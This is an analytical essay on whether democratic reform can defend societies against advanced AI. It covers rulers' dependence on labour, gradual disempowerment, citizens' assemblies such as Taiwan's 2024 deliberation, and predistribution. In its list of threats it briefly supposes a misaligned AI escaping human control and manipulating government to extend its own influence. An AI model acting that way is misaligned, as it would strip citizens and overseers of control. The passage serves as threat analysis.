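# Whether democratic reform is a sufficient defence against advanced AI, or only a partial one

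## What the claim says and what would make a defence sufficient

Democratic reform as a defence against advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that a democracy can protect itself from very capable AI by improving how it makes, checks and corrects decisions. The idea gained ground in 2023, by which time Meta and OpenAI were paying for trials of it. Democracy was already in retreat. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, noted in January 2026 that the average person had no more democracy in 2024 than in 1985, and that autocracies (91) outnumbered democracies (88) for the first time in twenty years. The dispute is over how much of the danger from AI democratic reform could remove, and how much it would leave to other measures.

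### The case for rebuilding democracy

Aviv Ovadya states the claim most clearly in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023). He argues that AI is pushing the world towards one of two bad futures. In "autocratic centralization", a few companies or authoritarian states alone control extraordinarily powerful systems. In "ungovernable decentralization", everyone has unrestricted access to those systems, and someone uses them to do massive and irreversible harm. Ovadya argues that avoiding both requires democratic capacity to grow along with technological power, which he thinks will not happen without heavy, early investment.

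He proposes four innovations. Representative deliberations, such as citizens' assemblies, bring together a small group chosen by lottery to resemble the population and give it time, pay and expert help to work through a question. AI augmentation means using AI to translate, summarise, assist facilitators and suggest points of agreement, so that deliberation can run across many languages and with far more people. In democracy-as-a-service, independent organisations run these processes for governments or companies, which lets expertise build up and spread. Under platform democracy, the corporations behind large platforms, and by extension AI developers, would put some of their policy decisions to such deliberations.

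Ovadya writes that the innovations "are not themselves solutions to the challenges around AI", only a foundation that may allow societies to act at the necessary speed and scale. In alignment (getting an AI system to operate according to chosen principles), for example, an assembly could help to choose the principles, but training a system to follow them is a technical problem that he leaves to engineers. He also concedes that AI is advancing far faster than the work on democratic innovation.

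Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a similar pair of futures but start from the "narrow corridor" of the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, in which liberty survives only where the power of the state and the power of society roughly balance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tip a country into a "despotic Leviathan", a state that sees and controls everything, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern people and groups with AI of their own. They find some encouragement in history, since democracies responded to the upheavals of industrialisation with social security and formal collective bargaining. But besides institutional change, their remedy includes technical safeguards, such as tools for protecting privacy and for inspecting how an AI system reaches its decisions, and they do not suggest that new institutions would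 be enough without them.

In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) treats democracy as an information system that people can hack. He finds three problems in institutions that date from the mid-eighteenth century. First, incentives are misaligned, so what benefits a small group often harms the whole. Second, the rules have loopholes that the rich exploit and use their power to keep open, such as a retirement account that sheltered $5 billion from American tax. Third, the system responds to harm after it happens, which made sense when one person could do only limited damage. Aviation and medicine already require permission in advance, but Schneier doubts that even this would be enough once a single breach of the rules can have global effects. He expects AI to make the hacking worse by finding new tax loopholes and drafting small pieces of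 legislation that subtly favour one party.

From this Schneier concludes that government must become agile enough to patch a loophole soon after somebody finds it, though he admits that agility can be hacked too. He calls the whole exercise "blue sky" thinking and says he has given no thought to how to make the transition, except to note that bad incentives and hacking would afflict it too, which leaves a large gap. He makes a good case that existing institutions are faulty, but most of the faults he identifies predate AI, and evidence of them does not show that reformed institutions would withstand the much greater strain of advanced AI.

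*Work in Progress* (2026), written by Geoff Mulgan and Alex Fischer for the British think-tank Demos, is a recent version of the claim. It draws on more than 50 democratic innovations from over 25 countries and treats democracy as a set of connected functions, including elections, scrutiny, public services and the supply of knowledge, each of which a country can upgrade.

### What counts as advanced AI and as reform

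Advanced AI is AI that can do most of the work of skilled people, including AI research, at least as well as they can. Bullock and colleagues use a similar threshold, "Expert AGI", meaning a system that at least matches the top tenth of skilled adults on most kinds of mental work. The definition includes AI research because a system that can do it may speed up the development of its successors. The threshold matters because a reform that works well against chatbots and forged videos may do nothing for a country in which employers and the state no longer need most of its people.

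A democratic reform is a deliberate change in how citizens make and correct decisions, or choose and check those who govern. It can create new institutions or change old ones. Safety research, controls on computer chip sales and arms treaties do not count, even when a democracy adopts them. If they did, the claim would be true by definition, because every useful thing a democratic government did about AI would count as a democratic reform.

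Reforms differ in what they change. Some, such as citizens' assemblies, improve deliberation. Others protect elections and public opinion, for instance by helping people find out where a text or picture came from. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that this kind of provenance and verification system should be built as a commons, because a commercial product cannot replenish the public legitimacy it draws on.

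Other reforms add checks on power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes extending constitutional checks and balances to AI, which it counts as a fourth actor in society, and writing them into statutes and enforceable oversight so that they survive political pressure. A more radical proposal of this type, published by Harvard's Ash Center (2024), argues that building AGI is a choice currently made by a few people at very few companies, so the public should get to approve the project itself as well as the guardrails around it.

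The remaining kind of reform is faster government. It includes Schneier's idea of agility. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI could let regulators adjust rules in real time. They also suggest that governments use threat models and forecasts to test how their institutions would cope with AGI before it arrives.

The four kinds can conflict. A faster executive is harder to check, and good deliberation takes time. AI can also change what an existing reform does. Many places let citizens force a vote on a law by collecting signatures, and the work involved has always limited how often people try. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI removes this limit by drafting the law, organising the campaign and tailoring the persuasion. Such votes become easier to organise and more frequent, with less deliberation behind them.

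### What the defence has to meet

The Living Library's *AI and democracy* describes a recent catalogue of 144 threats from AI to democracy and 103 strategies against them, drawn from ten existing frameworks. Six dangers cover most of what matters in judging whether democratic reform is a sufficient defence.

- Citizens lose their leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service, and advanced AI could end that dependence.
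- Somebody manipulates public opinion. In Journal of Democracy's *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, a collection of essays, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner warn that AI-written material can flood the media and even private correspondence, and mislead officials as well as voters.
- A few people seize power, using AI in place of the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal would otherwise stop them.
- Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, slips out of human control. Bullock and colleagues consider the possibility that it would manipulate the machinery of government to extend its own influence.
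- Hostile foreign states gain the upper hand. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, expects automated armies and cheaper repression to favour autocrats and to wear away the advantages that have let democracies outperform dictatorships.
- Small groups obtain weapons of mass harm. Ovadya names AI-assisted biological attacks, and Schneier has the same fear about synthetic biology.

Writers disagree about which of these is worst. Von Knebel puts the automation of labour and rising inequality at the top. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the loss of leverage is the deeper problem. It criticises the literature for dwelling on deepfakes and bots, which distort a political contest but leave the balance of power between citizens and rulers roughly unchanged. Voters may see it differently. When the Carnegie Endowment surveyed Californians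 in 2025, 57 per cent were very concerned about AI-generated content in elections.

For judging reform, how the threats rank matters less than whether they arise in the relation between citizens and those who govern them. Lost leverage, manipulated opinion and a seizure of power all do, and democratic reform changes that relation directly. A misaligned AI, a foreign army or an engineered virus could ruin even a country whose government was fully accountable to its citizens, so any help from reform against these would have to be indirect.

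### Necessary, sufficient and partial

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) explains the terms with a locked front door. I must use my key to open the door without violence, so using the key is a necessary condition of opening it that way. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. If the door is also bolted on the inside, the key is still necessary but not sufficient, because the bolt keeps the door shut after I turn the key. Turning the key and drawing the bolt are together sufficient to free the door.

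If there is another way into the house, such as an open window, the key is what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS condition. It is insufficient by itself but a necessary part of a combination of factors that is sufficient, and other combinations would also be sufficient.

A sufficient defence is a measure that would keep a democracy safe from a stated danger even if nothing else were done. A partial defence lowers the danger, or makes other measures possible, but does not remove the danger on its own. It can be worth having even if it is unnecessary, like a dog that scares off some burglars. Any claim that a defence is sufficient has to name the danger, because a reform might be sufficient against forged campaign videos and useless against a virus.

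Much writing on reform blurs the difference between a necessary defence and a sufficient one. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a chapter whose central idea is that democracies survive when people treat them as evolving systems, open to repair and redesign. Taken literally, this means that treating them this way is sufficient for survival. The safer reading is that democracies that never redesign themselves fail, which makes redesign necessary but leaves open whether it is enough. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* is more exact, calling reducing particular harms necessary but no substitute for redesigning institutions. Ovadya calls reinventing democratic infrastructure "critically necessary", but even a good argument that reform is necessary does not settle whether it is sufficient.

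### Stopping a danger, or choosing what stops it

Reform could be sufficient in two different senses. In the direct sense, the reform itself stops the danger. For example, a constitutional rule might forbid the executive to replace soldiers or police with AI systems unless the legislature and a court both consent. If the rule held, it would close one route to a coup without anyone having to make a further decision. Direct sufficiency is plausible, if at all, only for dangers that arise between citizens and their government. Reform cannot directly stop a virus, because voting methods have no effect on pathogens.

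Democratic reform is a sufficient defence in the enabling sense if a reformed democracy would reliably adopt whatever else is needed. It counts as sufficient even though it relies on these other measures, because nobody would have to bring them about separately. The argument is that if the country improves how it makes decisions, those decisions will lead to safety research, export controls and treaties.

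The enabling version is the strongest form of the claim, and it is close to what reformers say they want. The AI & Democracy Foundation, which Ovadya runs, says that society needs better ways of making critical decisions before it is too late, but it does not promise that assemblies will contain AI. The enabling version also has an answer to the obvious objection that voting cannot make a machine behave well. Citizens can vote to fund the people who might make AI behave well, or to ban anyone from building it until those people succeed.

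The enabling claim asks for a lot, though, as one of Ovadya's own examples makes clear. When a developer publishes a model openly, others can retrain it to strip out its safeguards, and nobody can take the release back. Say that the next such model could help its users to make a biological weapon. For a citizens' assembly to protect the country, the following would all have to happen:

1. The assembly, or whoever sets its agenda, recognises the danger while the model is still unreleased.
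2. Its members reach a sound conclusion, for instance that the release should not go ahead.
3. The government turns the conclusion into law and enforces it.
4. Other countries where developers could publish a similar model do the same.

If any step fails, or comes a month late, the model will already be in circulation, however well the assembly deliberated. Defence against misaligned AI also requires an adequate technical remedy. If none exists, the only sound decision is not to build the system, which again depends on other countries.

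A sufficient defence must also work reliably. Suppose, for illustration, that a reformed democracy has a 95 per cent chance of responding adequately to each of the six dangers. If the chances are independent, it has about a 74 per cent chance of responding adequately to all six. At 99 per cent each, the combined chance is about 94 per cent. Real chances would not be independent, since a government that handles one danger well is probably competent to handle the next, so the combined chance would be higher than these figures. Still, a process that only improves the odds of a good decision is a partial defence, however large the improvement.

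The AI & Democracy Foundation observes that politicians and corporations have structural reasons to avoid the decisions AI requires, some of which would mean giving up the chance of immense power. Yet they would usually have to approve democratic reform before it could begin. The foundation's answer is to build both the supply of good processes and the demand for them. It also keeps a public list, introduced in The Living Library's *The Democratic Capabilities Gap Map*, of the capabilities deliberative systems still need before they can handle AI. So even the people most committed to this approach think a sufficient version does not yet exist.

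The theory behind enabling sufficiency is older than the debate over AI. Knight and Johnson's article *The Priority of Democracy* (2007) argued that democracy deserves its special place because it is useful for choosing among other institutions, such as markets and courts. In their later book, they accept that a democracy may sensibly choose not to make some decisions democratically, as when the US Congress hands monetary policy to the Federal Reserve. By the same reasoning, a democracy could hand the licensing of dangerous AI to an expert agency. In a passage from the book quoted in *Pragmatist theory of democracy* (2012), Knight and Johnson credit democracy with making it easier to experiment with institutions, monitoring whether they work, and monitoring itself.

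The enabling claim depends on those strengths. But Knight and Johnson present them as comparative, meaning that democracy does these things better than the existing alternatives. A system can be the best available at correcting its mistakes and still correct them too slowly, or miss one that it cannot recover from.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule raised two more objections in *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy* (2013). "Second-order democracy" is his term for the arrangement Knight and Johnson defend, in which the people choose their institutions, including some that are not themselves democratic. One risk is that the people, facing an enemy or an emergency, follow proper procedure in voting to suspend democracy for a while, and the temporary ruler never leaves. Vermeule asks on what grounds a defender of the theory could object to that vote if the people really are the best judges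 of which institutions they need. A race with a hostile state for advanced AI could plausibly be such an emergency.

The opposite risk is that the public will not tolerate the limits it chose for itself. Vermeule's example is the Athenian assembly of 406 BCE. By Xenophon's account, it ordered the deaths of generals who had just won a naval battle, without the trial its own rules required, because a storm had kept them from rescuing stranded sailors. Vermeule sees a milder version whenever an angry public overrules experts on risk. He calls both risks contingent, and many democracies have left their central banks and courts alone for decades. An agency with the power to halt the training of an AI model would face a harder test, because it would have to keep that power while halting was expensive and unpopular, and before any disaster had shown the public what the power was for.

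## What makes governments answerable to citizens, and how automation weakens it

A law that lets an agency halt an AI project, or lets voters dismiss a government, holds only while the people strong enough to break it have reasons not to. According to one structural account of democracy, most of those reasons come from rulers' dependence on ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight. Rulers share power to keep those people willing. Rules still matter on this view, but much of their force comes from that dependence. If this view is right, it is a problem for democratic reform, most of which rewrites the rules without changing the dependence.

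In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors distinguish explicit ways of keeping a state working in its people's interest, such as voting, from implicit ones. The implicit pressures exist because a state cannot function without people's cooperation. It needs taxpayers to comply, clerks to process files and police officers to carry out orders they might refuse. They suspect that these implicit pressures may matter more than elections, and that people overlook them because nobody has ever seen a state without them.

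*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* extends this argument to civil society, the rule of law and organised political parties, which some researchers describe as a protective belt around democracy. In industrial societies, workers concentrated in cities could halt production by striking, and this power backed up those institutions. The post warns against assuming that the institutions would work the same way once rulers no longer need those workers.

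### Why elites shared power, and why democracies lasted

Von Knebel reviewed the research on why modern democracies arose and survived, then asked how large-scale automation would affect each cause. He set revolutions aside and looked at countries where elites gave up some of their power, a route he considers more common and less prone to reversal. These cases raise the question of why an elite would share power.

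The clearest pattern is that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when leaders needed large numbers of citizens to risk their lives and found armies easier to raise if they offered political rights in exchange. Wars also meant higher taxes, and citizens wanted the vote in return for those too. The timing alone does not prove the motive, since major wars also discredit governments and disrupt much else. Drones are unlikely to replace whole armies soon, but von Knebel expects automated warfare to end the need to offer the vote in exchange for military service. The need for war taxes may last longer than the need for soldiers.

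Owners of capital in Britain and the United States also came to depend on an educated workforce in the late nineteenth century, which made universal schooling attractive to people who would once have resented paying for it. But, as von Knebel notes, an individual factory owner had little to gain from schooling, because it took decades to pay off and its benefits spread across the whole economy. AI developers still compete for scarce talent, but a country can meet that need by educating a small minority.

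Economic growth has also gone together with democracy, so regularly that the political scientist Carles Boix called the correlation the strongest in his field. In von Knebel's account, growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from voters who might tax them, and less still if they could move their capital abroad. It is unsettled whether growth causes democracy or results from it. AI will probably keep economies growing, but if a few people own the computing power and data, the rich will again have a lot to lose from democracy. The evidence on AI and inequality is mixed so far. An OECD report found no effect on inequality between occupations and a decrease within them.

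Von Knebel doubts that fear of armed revolt was the driving force. Across the world, heavily armed populations are not much more likely to live in democracies. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and it still took NATO air power to bring Gaddafi down. Defenders of the theory reply that a revolt only has to be expensive to suppress. Gun ownership is also a poor measure of unrest, because strikes and riots can hurt a government without guns. The evidence about guns therefore does not address the argument of the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), who gives unrest a central role. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* argues that European elites gave up wealth and power partly because disorder would stop their factories, and that advanced economies built welfare states to head off socialist revolution.

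None of this explains why democracies lasted after the wars ended. Von Knebel finds that they have three advantages over autocracies. Their economies grow faster, and one study estimates that democratisation raises income per head by about 20 per cent. They tend to win wars, although this may be because they choose their wars more carefully, or because whatever makes a country democratic also makes it good at fighting. They also process information better than centralised regimes such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not absorb enough of it to run an economy. The evidence that democracies are more innovative is mixed. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found that they are, but others found no link.

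He thinks the advantage in information is the most likely to vanish, because AI could let a central government process data on a scale Soviet planners never managed. This is plausible but incomplete, because autocrats also get false reports from frightened officials, and more computing power would not by itself make those officials honest.

Von Knebel acknowledges that democracy is too young to provide large samples, and that many other factors could confound the comparisons. He also concentrated on causes that automation would probably affect, and largely set aside others, such as experience of political pluralism and having democratic neighbours. This biases his review towards finding that automation threatens the foundations of democracy, because it leaves out most of the foundations that automation would not affect. The review still supports a more modest finding, that rulers' need for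 citizens probably helped to produce democracy through several channels, and that advanced AI would weaken nearly all of them at once.

### The arithmetic of leverage

The structural view comes down to an inequality. Rulers keep a concession while it costs them less than the cooperation they would lose by withdrawing it. Let C be the cost of the concession as a share of the state's income, d the share of that income that depends on labour, and w the share of workers who would stop cooperating. The concession is worth keeping while

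C < d × w

The following numbers are invented for illustration. If 60 per cent of state income depends on labour and half the workers stop working, the ruler loses 30 per cent of that income. If only 5 per cent depends on labour, the same walkout costs 2.5 per cent. A concession that prevents the walkout but costs 20 per cent of state income is therefore worth keeping only in the first case. The walkout and the concession would cost the same if labour supported 40 per cent of state income.

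Today's democracies are above that point. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment made up just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain. On the illustrative numbers, the American share could fall a long way before workers lost their leverage over the government, but the British share could fall only six points. AI can also reduce w by making it harder to organise. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases quell it.

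Growth has the opposite effect. Suppose AI makes the state in the second case ten times richer, while the concession still costs the same amount of money. It now takes 2 per cent of state income instead of 20, which is less than the 2.5 per cent at risk, so the ruler keeps it. A very rich state might therefore go on paying for pensions and hospitals out of mild self-interest. Growth doesn't make political concessions easier to accept in this way, because a government that can be voted out may lose power however rich the state is. Citizens are thus more likely to lose power before income, much as in the Gulf monarchies, which provide services to their citizens without giving them much say. Von Knebel thinks such regimes might prove to be the most stable autocracies, because people would support them.

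The calculation also treats the state as a single ruler who can act alone, so the inequality measures the motive to take power away from citizens but not the opportunity. In a working democracy, a leader who wanted to withdraw the vote would need help from legislators, judges, officials and police, many of whom would be worse off as a result. AI that can replace officials and soldiers would reduce the number of people who have to agree.

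### Gradual disempowerment and the oil states

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a country could reach the second case without anyone planning it. In its scenario, firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that leave decisions to AI. Governments face the same pressure from rival states, and they have a further reason to use AI officials, which do not build up power bases of their own. Labour's share of American income, which has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, falls towards zero. Most income tax disappears with it, as does much of the consumer spending that gives companies a reason to care what people want. Politicians still win elections, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

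People might be richer than ever while this happens, which Kulveit and his co-authors call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. People also can't count on one part of society to correct another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against laws that would slow the replacement. The paper calls for faster and more representative democratic processes, among other things, but concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

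Carvalho describes an extreme version of this argument, a catastrophe that he thinks worth guarding against but does not forecast. The owner of sufficiently capable robots would need nobody, whereas even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith, and custom bound him to them. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays wages and several kinds of tax. It converts the factory to make household robots, which grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family no longer buys or sells anything, so there are no transactions to tax. Workers might meanwhile also lose bargaining power because students who see AI outperform most programmers decide not to learn programming.

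He concludes that elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. That goes too far, because paying to keep the public calm could still make sense for elites if the cost were small relative to their wealth. His scenario also requires robots that can do nearly all physical work, and an elite that acts as a bloc and loses its sympathy for everyone else. He gives reasons to expect each of these, but doesn't estimate how likely they are to occur together.

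Oil-dependent countries provide the closest thing to a test of the structural view. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea of the rentier state, whose government gets its income from selling a natural resource rather than from taxing its people. *Rentierism and Democracy*, a university blog post, summarises the political scientist Michael Ross's explanation of why such states tend to be undemocratic. Oil needs few workers and its revenue goes straight to the government, which can then keep taxes low and buy loyalty through patronage. Citizens who pay little tax feel less entitled to demand a say. *The Intelligence Curse* extends the theory to AI, and argues that states and companies that earn their money from AI would stop investing in people because they would get no return on educating or employing them.

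The record of oil states is less uniform than this suggests. Carnegie Endowment (2008) cites Kuwait as a country whose growing reliance on oil should have deepened its autocracy but had not. That example is weaker now, because the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution in 2024. The United States and Canada are stronger exceptions. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that both countries industrialised with the help of resource revenue and remained democratic throughout. They suggest that the curse may be limited to particular periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s, or to particular places. Neftegaz.ru, a trade publication, adds that Norway, Canada and Britain were established democracies before they struck oil, so strong courts and tax systems may protect a country if they are in place first.

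Norway's example should give some comfort to today's democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before the new wealth arrived. But Norway's government still needed its citizens, because oil can pay for an army and a civil service but cannot staff them. Advanced AI might do both, so in this respect it is more dangerous than the experience of oil states suggests.

Most AI profits would go first to private companies, whereas oil money reaches the treasury directly. Dorrell warns that a government that depends on taxes from a few technology companies could become more responsive to them than to voters. Carvalho expects such a government would have to make a deal with the AI industry, which would give the industry a say in what the state pays for.

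### Whether protection can outlast dependence

Democracies already support many people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. This shows that individuals can have rights and incomes without economic leverage of their own, but not that everybody could. Pensioners used to work, most workers expect to become pensioners, and other voters have parents who may need a pension. People who do not work have the same protections as a majority who do, and nobody knows how well those protections would hold if the majority lost its leverage too. Still, pensioners do well in democracies largely because they vote, and politicians who need votes will court people who produce nothing. Voting gives citizens some power that does not depend on their labour, as long as the government honours the result.

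Law and habit can also survive the conditions that produced them. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and no American lost the vote because of it. If people had the vote only in exchange for military service, we would expect someone to have tried to take it back. Generations who grow up with elections come to regard them as a right, and officials build careers on enforcing the rules. This is the best of the replies, but the evidence comes from countries whose governments stopped depending on citizens in one way and still depended on them in others. When conscription ended, governments still needed workers and taxpayers. Habit also offers little protection once it starts to break. Von Knebel cites research finding that only about a fifth of democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoid a complete breakdown.

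Another objection is that people will see this coming and fight it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises these scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. He says they show society sliding into catastrophe with no counter-mobilisation or serious conflict. He also argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when depositors who fear a bank failure cause one. The backlash against AI could therefore begin long before AI can do most people's jobs.

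Some workers have already won limits on automation by striking. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers went on strike for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, and won protection only against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters secured limits on the use of AI in scripts after a strike of nearly five months.

Jedlička is right that the scenarios underrate resistance, but a little unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does consider whether people would notice and coordinate. It argues that they might still fail to stop disempowerment, because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state spill over into one another. Neither side knows whether resistance or these pressures would be stronger. But the dockworkers and screenwriters won by withholding their labour, and automation would take that power away. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed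 early, and its gains will last only if they do not depend on strikes.

### Owning a share of the machines

If income is going to flow to capital instead of labour, the obvious response would be for citizens to own the capital. On Point's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?* credits the political scientist Jacob Hacker with naming the general approach. Predistribution means preventing inequality by spreading the sources of income, instead of taxing and transferring afterwards.

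Huang and Manning's main argument in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* is that by the time mass unemployment makes redistribution urgent, the owners of AI may be strong enough to escape taxation, and citizens too weak to insist on it. They also argue that the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of their profits if these become enormous, would come too late. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* likewise objects that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated.

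Their alternatives include a national fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. Taxes on AI profits could finance it, or companies could hand over shares in return for the publicly funded research they have used. A haulage firm might contribute equity in return for permission to run driverless lorries, so the drivers it replaces would own part of the fleet. The model is Norway, which taxes oil at 78 per cent, puts the money into a public fund and has one of the lowest levels of inequality in the world. Norway is also good evidence against *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), which argues that democratic oversight does nothing to reverse the inequality that private economic power creates, and that expecting such oversight to restrain AI companies is "simply delusional".

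Ownership can also spread through savings. Noema's *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around* recommends the Australian system, in which contributions from employers and employees have built a pension fund worth $4.2 trillion since 1991, more than the country's annual output. But those contributions come out of employment, so a country that wants to copy Australia has to do so while most people still have jobs, and the lowest-paid workers will end up with the smallest stakes.

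Any of these schemes could keep people out of poverty, but they might not keep a government answerable. Workers can withhold labour that employers and the state need, while a shareholder who is angry with the government has nothing comparable to withdraw, because the machines run whether or not she approves. Her dividend is a legal claim that she relies on the state to enforce. In *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, a panel published by The UnPopulist, Saffron Huang asked what incentive companies would have to keep honouring a promise of basic income. The same question applies to a government's incentive to keep honouring shareholders' claims.

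*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that state redistribution could make matters worse. A government funded by taxes depends on its citizens, but if they come to live on its payments, they depend on the government and it gains leverage over them. A national AI fund has this flaw if ministers control the dividend. Tax cuts can have a similar effect. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported a proposal by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos that the lower-earning half of Americans should pay no federal income tax. They would have more money, but on the structural view the government would have one less reason to listen to them.

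Ordinary people's shares are therefore harder to confiscate if billionaires hold the same kind under the same law, because seizing them would frighten the billionaires too. A separate citizens' fund would be easier to seize. But the small shareholders' security then depends on rich people's need for reliable courts, and a government could still tax small holdings more heavily or strip them of voting rights.

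Voting shares come closer to the old kind of leverage, since a fund with a large enough stake could order a company to stop doing something. But if the government appoints the fund's managers, they answer to citizens only while the government does. Huang and Manning also suggest treating computing power as a public utility, with a basic allocation for everyone. This might let citizens refuse to supply something AI companies need. But the chips would sit in guarded data centres, and whoever controlled the guards could ignore the refusal.

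Kulveit and his co-authors raise another doubt about capital. English landowners held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good reason not to own the wrong assets, but a weaker objection to owning a share of the AI industry, which would grow along with the rest of the economy.

A legal claim to income does not replace the power to withhold cooperation, but it can support other forms of power. People with money of their own can fund parties, newspapers and lawsuits, and can more safely oppose a government that does not control their pay. Broad ownership is therefore a partial defence against the loss of leverage, and probably the most useful of the reforms that address that loss. Achieving it through taxation alone would be expensive. Dorrell reports that when researchers at the International Monetary Fund modelled a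 15 per cent tax on capital income in Britain, households lost more than twice as much income as the tax raised. Capital can also leave the country. The owners of AI companies have strong reasons to resist, and citizens have the best chance of overcoming that resistance while the economy and the treasury still depend on their work.

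## Citizens' assemblies and AI-assisted deliberation

Citizens who want to use the leverage they still have must first agree on what to ask for. Few people have studied how to govern AI, so an ordinary poll mostly records first impressions. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot (sortition), try to improve on polls by letting people study the question first. According to *Can We Save Democracy?*, The Nation's review of a book by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, more than 700 such bodies had met in over 50 countries by 2023.

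### From the question to the official response

*Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, documents a March 2024 online assembly on AI and false information. A Taiwanese university ran the assembly for the ministry with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

1. The organisers set four questions. The first was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or supervision by the government. The others concerned how platforms should use AI to keep information accurate.
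2. They held the lottery by sending 200,000 text messages at random. They received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1 per cent.
3. They balanced the sample by choosing people whose gender, age and region matched the national population, and added some who work in digital industries. In the end 447 people took part.
4. Before the discussion, participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, which seven experts had reviewed. They also watched two short videos.
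5. They talked in 44 groups of about ten. Software managed speaking time and encouraged quiet members, and each group put questions to a panel of eight experts.
6. Participants then answered a survey that they had also taken beforehand.
7. The ministry responded by discussing the results with international technology companies and linking them to a draft law against fraud.

All the discussion took place in one afternoon. Strictly speaking, this was a deliberative poll, which ends in a survey. A full citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and writes joint recommendations. Austria's 2022 climate assembly, for example, met over six weekends.

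Discussion made the participants more cautious. Support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points to 55.6 per cent, a change that an ordinary poll would have missed. Support for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI fell by only 4.4 points, to 85.5 per cent. Participants' scores on a knowledge test also rose slightly, by about half a question.

The survey was less useful on the first of the four questions. Some 85 per cent agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for accurate information, and 86 per cent agreed that the government should, so at least 71 per cent agreed with both. A group that had to write one recommendation would have found it harder to avoid choosing between the two.

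### What a lottery guarantees

A fair lottery gives each view seats roughly in proportion to its public support. If a share p of the public holds a view, a random panel of n people will contain n × p holders on average. The typical deviation from that average is

√(n × p × (1 − p))

If 10 per cent of the public hold a view, a randomly drawn panel of 100 would include 10 people who hold it on average. About three panels in four would include between 7 and 13, and about one in 38,000 would include none. But more than a third of panels would have nobody from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the public. Small discussion tables are also more likely to leave views out, and about a third of random tables of ten would have nobody with the 10 per cent view.

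Close votes are also unreliable. If 55 per cent of the public would support a policy after deliberation, a panel of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of containing fewer than 50 supporters. With 447 members, the chance that supporters are a minority falls to about 2 per cent.

These figures assume that everyone invited accepts. If people with the 10 per cent view are twice as likely to accept as everyone else, the panel of 100 will contain about 18 of them, and a larger panel would over-represent them just as much. Balancing the panel by age or region corrects this only if the view is correlated with age or region.

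Taiwan's sample was meant to be balanced but ended up far from it. The organisers wanted about half the participants to be people who need a computer or the internet at work, to match the workforce, but 93 per cent of those who took part said they did. Only 12 per cent had no education beyond secondary school. These distortions are serious in a deliberation about AI, because people who rarely use computers may have different worries about it.

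### Mapping opinion with Polis

An assembly of a few hundred people leaves out almost everyone. Polis, an open-source platform, lets many more people take part without meeting. As Gelauff (2026) explains in *It Takes Three to Converse*, participants see one statement at a time, no longer than 140 characters, and click agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on. Polis became famous through vTaiwan, a project that involved the Taiwanese public in legislation and used Polis to consult people on how to regulate Uber. The largest conversation Gelauff found, run by a German political movement, had 33,547 participants.

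The software records votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), the software treats each person as a point in a space with one dimension per statement. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces the space to a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the difference between people as possible. People who voted alike end up close together, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into groups. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that separates people best, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

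Polis then looks for statements that are popular both inside and outside each group, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls group informed consensus. Suppose 90 participants fall into one group and 10 into another. One statement has the support of 90 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one, or 82 per cent of all participants. Another has the support of 70 per cent of each group. A simple count would rank the first statement higher, but the second better represents common ground.

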